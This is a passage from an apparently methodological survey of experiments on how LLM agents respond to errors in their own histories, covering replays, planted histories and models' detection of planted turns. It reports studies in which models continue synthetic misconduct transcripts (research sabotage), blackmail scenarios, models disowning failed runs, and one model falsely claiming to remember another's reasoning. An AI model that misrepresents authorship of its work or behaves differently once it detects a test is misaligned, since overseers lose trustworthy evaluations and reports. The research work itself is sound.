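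Across 23,322 deletions, a document's value to such a reader was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the run (−0.026). The measure of effect combined changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. By this measure, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent even though they didn't help the reader.

That share probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average the answers improved very slightly. Deleting even a useless document changes the text the agent reads, which can change its later searches for better or worse. The study set the model to always choose its most likely next token, which reduces chance variation but doesn't prevent this effect. Replays that deleted an obviously irrelevant document would have shown how often the effect occurs. The near-zero correlation is also less striking than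 it looks, because the reader did so badly that only 3.3% of documents improved its answer at all.

The paper offers other evidence for its explanation. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. Some of this gap may come from names in the user's question, which are likely to appear in both the relevant documents and the searches.

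In the Hawaii run, an observation influenced the result through the agent's own text. The passage supplied a name, the agent put it in a query, and the query returned the answer. *Bridge Evidence* deleted only documents, but deleting one of the agent's thoughts and replaying the run in the same way would measure the thought's effect on the same scale.

An experimenter can also measure the indirect path by changing the files an agent has left behind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, in which programming agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the experimenters reset the project to correct code before each one, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. The study attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited code.

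### The cost of replaying

Redrawing every step of a 20-step run 50 times, and letting the agent finish each time, takes 10,500 new steps, the same number as in 525 complete runs. Even 50 replays per step may be too few. If redrawing from step 3 leads to a Tuesday booking 86% of the time and redrawing from step 4 does so 95% of the time, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. An investigator would need about 160 replays from each step for an 80% chance of detecting it. Forcing the corrected note lowers the booking rate from 95% to about 3%, a drop large enough to detect with a handful of replays, but the investigator must already suspect the note to try this.

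Many environments can't be reset. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Even a simulated environment can be hard to restore exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats identifying which archived failures can be reconstructed well enough as a prerequisite for analyzing causes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an error of this kind that comparing restored copies only with each other would miss. They saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and ran a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers,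 so different tool calls failed after the restart. Saving that position removed every difference. The final score was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would also have missed the error. Whether such differences affect an agent run by a language model is untested.

In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this work by replaying a single decision. They keep the run fixed up to that point, edit what the model reads, sample the next action several times, and compare the results with samples from the original text. This needs no working environment, and later random choices can't obscure the result. But using it on the booking at step 20 would again mean editing a finished transcript, with the false claim still in trip.txt.

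## Do tests with planted histories show how a model treats its own outputs?

Many of the experiments so far gave a model a history that someone else had written or edited. If an experimenter inserts the false note about the refundable fare, the booking agent's next action shows how it treats that note. The agent may respond differently to a note it wrote itself.

The alternative is to wait for the agent to make its own mistakes, but a hard task produces both early and late errors. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent's error rates on them match those of the careful and careless authors in the earlier example, a later step is wrong 36% of the time after a wrong first step and 19% of the time after a correct one, even if no error causes another.

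Planting errors solves this problem because the experimenter decides which runs contain them and can use the same tasks with and without errors. Tsui also argues for planting because a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, whereas an experimenter can plant a mistake that the model is known to correct elsewhere. The drawback is that the model did not write the planted text and may be able to detect this.

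### Preference questions

"Prefill awareness" is a model's ability to tell planted turns from its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured it with 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games. They avoided serious topics because a model that refuses to continue a speech about taking over the world may object to the content without noticing that someone planted it. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which the model always chose the same option, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

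In the main test, the planted text argued for the option the model had rejected. The team inserted it as part of the model's reasoning, as about the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. The planted reasoning and answers broke off mid-sentence, and the model continued from there.

Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of the text was not its own. Resistance means that its final answer departs from the planted position, whether or not it noticed anything. The team scored detection as

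balanced accuracy = (share of plants disowned + share of own text claimed) / 2

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the plants that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never identified its own text as planted. Its balanced accuracy for planted reasoning was 67.6%, equivalent to detecting about 35% of the plants with no false alarms. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the reasoning plants.

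Across models, types of plant and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was 0.08, so conditions with more detection did not generally have more resistance. Detection and resistance can still be correlated within a single condition. For planted reasoning, the published figures for Opus 4.5 give roughly the following results.

| | Resisted | Followed |
|---|---|---|
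| Detected | 24% | 11% |
| Not detected | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 resisted about 69% of the plants it detected and 38% of those it didn't. This doesn't show that detection caused resistance, because the model answered the detection question after finishing its reply, and having resisted may have given it a clue that something was planted. When the team let it explain its verdicts, it cited a contradiction for half of the planted earlier replies it detected, typically between the planted reply and its final answer.

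The detection rates also depend heavily on the question. With the most helpful wording, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of planted reasoning, while a question that didn't mention tampering lowered its accuracy. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing with the standard question. But when the team had another model rewrite the planted reasoning in a cute internet dialect, Gemma detected 96% of it.

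### Foreign style and foreign opinions

In the main test, the tested model itself had written the planted text, on instruction to argue for a given option. The team then had other models rephrase this text without changing its arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no detectable effect for Gemini 3 Flash. (The odds are the probability of detection divided by the probability of no detection.) Rephrasing had essentially no consistent effect on resistance.

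Resistance depended mainly on whether the planted text opposed the model's preference. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the preference as when it agreed. For the Claude models, the odds of detection were only about 1.7 times as high when the text opposed the preference.

A foreign style therefore mostly helps a model notice that text was planted, while the model is more likely to depart from the text when the opinion is foreign. It could do so without any sense of who wrote the text, by reconsidering the question and reaching its usual answer. It might do the same after a contrary argument it had really written. The experiment can't test this, because the team kept only questions on which the model had never chosen the other option. A high resistance rate therefore doesn't prove that a model treats planted text differently from its own.

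When the model writing the plants was first shown five of the tested model's ordinary replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from between 9% and 35% to between 0% and 6%. Resistance fell by less. A plant that is harder to recognise will still give misleading results if its content is something the tested model would rarely write.

### Agent transcripts

Wang and colleagues also used 500 synthetic agent runs that showed serious misconduct, such as research sabotage. They had each model continue the runs, then asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these histories. The team could not measure the false-alarm rate, meaning how often Opus 4.5 disowns its own misconduct, because they had no runs in which it had really behaved this way. A model that disowned every record of misconduct, including its own, would have scored 100%.

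In a separate test with 331 serious questions, some about seeking power and others about ordinary ethics, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the objectionable reasoning planted, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the planted text was only 52.7%. It usually treated the text as a leading question or as its own mistake. So bad content alone doesn't always make a model disown a text, which is weak evidence against the simplest alternative explanation of the 88%. But choosing between two options is very different from an agent run with many tool calls.

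If Opus 4.5 did recognise the misconduct as planted, tests of whether models continue misconduct, such as UK AISI's, are harder to interpret. A model might stop because it noticed that the misconduct was planted, but still continue misconduct it had started itself.

Each model had produced some of the harmless transcripts, so the team could measure false alarms on them. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on programming runs and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. A general ability to recognise one's own text should not vary this much with the type of transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost every programming run, including most of its own successful ones, so a model can disown many transcripts while having little ability to tell which are its own.

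Some models also seemed to judge authorship by success. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming run as their own if it had solved the problem than if it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. If a model tends to disown failures, planting an error in a history changes the content and also makes the model less likely to accept the history as its own.

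The test software added another clue when it reloaded GPT-5.2's transcripts. It attached hidden tags to the assistant's messages, which other models could see but people reading the logs couldn't. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when explaining its answers. In chats, keeping the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points. In programming runs, the rate moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction, a difference of four runs out of 47 that could be chance. Checking a planted history therefore requires reading the raw text sent to the model, not just the version on screen.

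Using real transcripts avoids some of these clues, but the tested model still didn't write the history it continues. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had three models from other companies continue them. An AI judge compared transcripts with a separate set of real sessions and picked the continued transcript as the real one 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions at about the same rate, 43%. In 900 runs, no model clearly stated that it was in a test.

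That is good evidence that the transcripts looked realistic. But Lim and Neo point out that they checked only whether a model suspected a test, not whether it noticed that another model had written its earlier turns. Even a transcript of a real session can differ from what the model continuing it would have written.

### Noticing without reporting

Models rarely mention a planted reply unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in 198 published conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. When asked how suspicious a reply was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a planted reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. The tested models didn't write the original replies either, so this test measures whether a model notices that a reply doesn't fit the others in the conversation, not whether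 it recognizes its own writing.

A planted history may affect a model even if the model doesn't mention it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Each of five large models was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies than when reading any of the others' replies to the same questions. The difference grew with model size and was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. It was also absent in a model trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant.

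This change in certainty and the model's answers to direct questions about planted text relied on different internal mechanisms. A model could therefore say it wrote the planted text and still respond to it as foreign. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after planted text differs from its natural behaviour. However, they tested fairly old models on simple prompts and don't know how the effect works in agent transcripts, where the model's own text alternates with tool results.

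### Which way does the bias run?

If a model gives less weight to text it recognises as planted, the experiment will understate how far it follows itself. Suppose an agent acts on a false note 60% of the time if it takes the note for its own, and 10% of the time if it spots the plant. If it spots 35% of plants, the experimenter will measure

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 10% = 42.5%

*Thought Branches* (2025) found a difference in this direction when it replaced sentences in models' reasoning, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, barely changed how often the model did these things. The effects were much larger when the same model generated a new sentence at the same point in its reasoning, and in some cases this eliminated the behaviour. Models often ignored or quickly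 overrode the planted sentences, which seemed out of place. But the regenerated sentences may also have expressed a bigger change of plan, so how well they fitted may not explain the whole difference.

A planted history can also overstate the effect if it contains a mistake the model would hardly ever make. This may explain why Gumaan's planted tool calls made repetition more likely, while a model was less likely to repeat its own failed calls when they stayed in its context than when they were deleted.

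Even an accurate measurement of a planted error's effect doesn't show how much harm such errors do in practice, which is

average harm = P(the agent makes the error) × effect of the error once made

Measuring the harm from a planted error doesn't show how often the agent would make that error itself. Suppose a foreign error raises the chance of failure by 0.4, but the agent would make it in only one run in a thousand. Its average harm is 0.0004. An error that raises the chance by 0.2 and occurs in 5% of runs has an average harm of 0.01, 25 times as much. The planted GPT-4o-mini run in the fund-manager experiment has this limitation, since most of the models that inherited its drift hadn't drifted under the same pressure themselves.

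Surprise may bias the results in the same direction. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single words to a fixed text and found that less expected words made the model's predictions of what came next less certain. In the running-sum experiment, the model probably assigned very low probability to the planted wrong totals, whereas its own errors would have been totals to which it assigned higher probability. The planted errors might therefore have reduced accuracy partly by making the model uncertain, rather than making it expect more mistakes. An experimenter could check this by planting wrong totals that the model itself had sometimes produced for the same sum.

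Explicit recognition is less of a worry in that experiment, because the planted answers were bare numbers with little style to recognise, and one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, almost never detected ordinary planted outputs. Planted errors did not affect Qwen3's thinking mode. It probably wasn't rejecting them as not its own, since the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected never mentioned the earlier answers. A small effect is harder to interpret in recent Claude models, which are better at detecting planted outputs.

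### Better designs

Planted text sampled from the same model has the right style, but it also has to fit the context. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that makes navigation decisions from images. It replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed passage sampled from the model's own outputs. The passage describes a right-turn exit sign, and the model received it with every navigation image, whether or not the image showed such a sign. If the model then turned left, it might have been following the image rather than ignoring its own reasoning.

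The goal-reversal test by Menon and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, because a model would have been unlikely to write its earlier history under the edited system prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey saw a similar effect on a small scale. They asked a model to describe haggis, then planted the opening words of its answer after a request to think of any food. The model became less certain as it continued, although it had written those words itself.

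Another design repairs a natural error instead of spoiling a correct step, so it tests errors the model really makes, in the situations where it makes them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes correcting a model's false claims while it is still writing, and either leaving the correction in the text the model reads or keeping it out. The correction can influence the rest of the answer only if the model reads it, so comparing the two versions would isolate that influence. Pakhomov and colleagues also started from agents' real errors when they rewrote the history of the grid task. But the repair is itself planted text, so these experiments need a neutral edit as a control, like the neutral note in the grid experiment.

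Presenting the same text as the model's own or someone else's keeps the content fixed, but changing the label often changes more than the apparent author. In Tsui's test, for example, the model continued from an error presented as its own but answered one presented as someone else's in a new reply. Khullar and colleagues separately varied who had actually written the code, but even their test may understate the leniency they found. The harness had removed the model's hidden reasoning, and the model had written the code without being asked to rate it, so the replayed text differed slightly from what the model would see in use.

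| Design | Main remaining weakness | Results that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter writes or alters the history | The errors may be implausible for the model | Running sum (Sinha and colleagues); altered counter (Serval) |
| Another model writes the history | Foreign style and foreign mistakes | Inherited drift (Menon and colleagues); continued misconduct (UK AISI); Lim and Neo |
| Same model writes it in another context | The text may not fit | Preference questions (Wang and colleagues); goal reversal (Menon and colleagues); *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* |
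| Same model redraws a step in place | Works only where its choices vary | *Thought Branches*; replays (Shah) |
| Experimenter repairs a natural error | The repair is planted | Grid task (Pakhomov and colleagues); *Features as Rewards* |
| Identical text appears as own or foreign | Position may change with the label | Tsui; Khullar and colleagues; latitude test (Kumaran and colleagues) |

Matched formatting can improve any of these designs. In the running-sum experiment, it ruled out clues such as the layout of the answers as an explanation for the difference in results between wrong and error-free histories. Serval went further by changing only one number in a transcript that the model had otherwise written itself.

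Redrawing a step could also remove the confound of difficulty without planting anything. Suppose the booking agent misreads the fine print nine times in ten. An experimenter could restart it at step 3 a hundred times and get about 90 false notes and 10 correct ones, all written by the same model after reading the same text. Chance alone decides which note a run gets, as in a randomised trial. The experimenter then lets every run continue and compares them:

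effect of the error = P(later error | own false note) − P(later error | own correct note)

The count of later errors would have to exclude actions that are wrong only because they rely on the note, such as the Tuesday booking. Otherwise, the result would mix self-conditioning with a cascade. The false notes might also come with less careful reasoning, and the comparison would then measure the effect of the whole step, not just the note. Finally, the method needs many redraws when errors are rare. If the agent misread the fine print once in a hundred attempts, collecting 50 false notes would take about 5,000.
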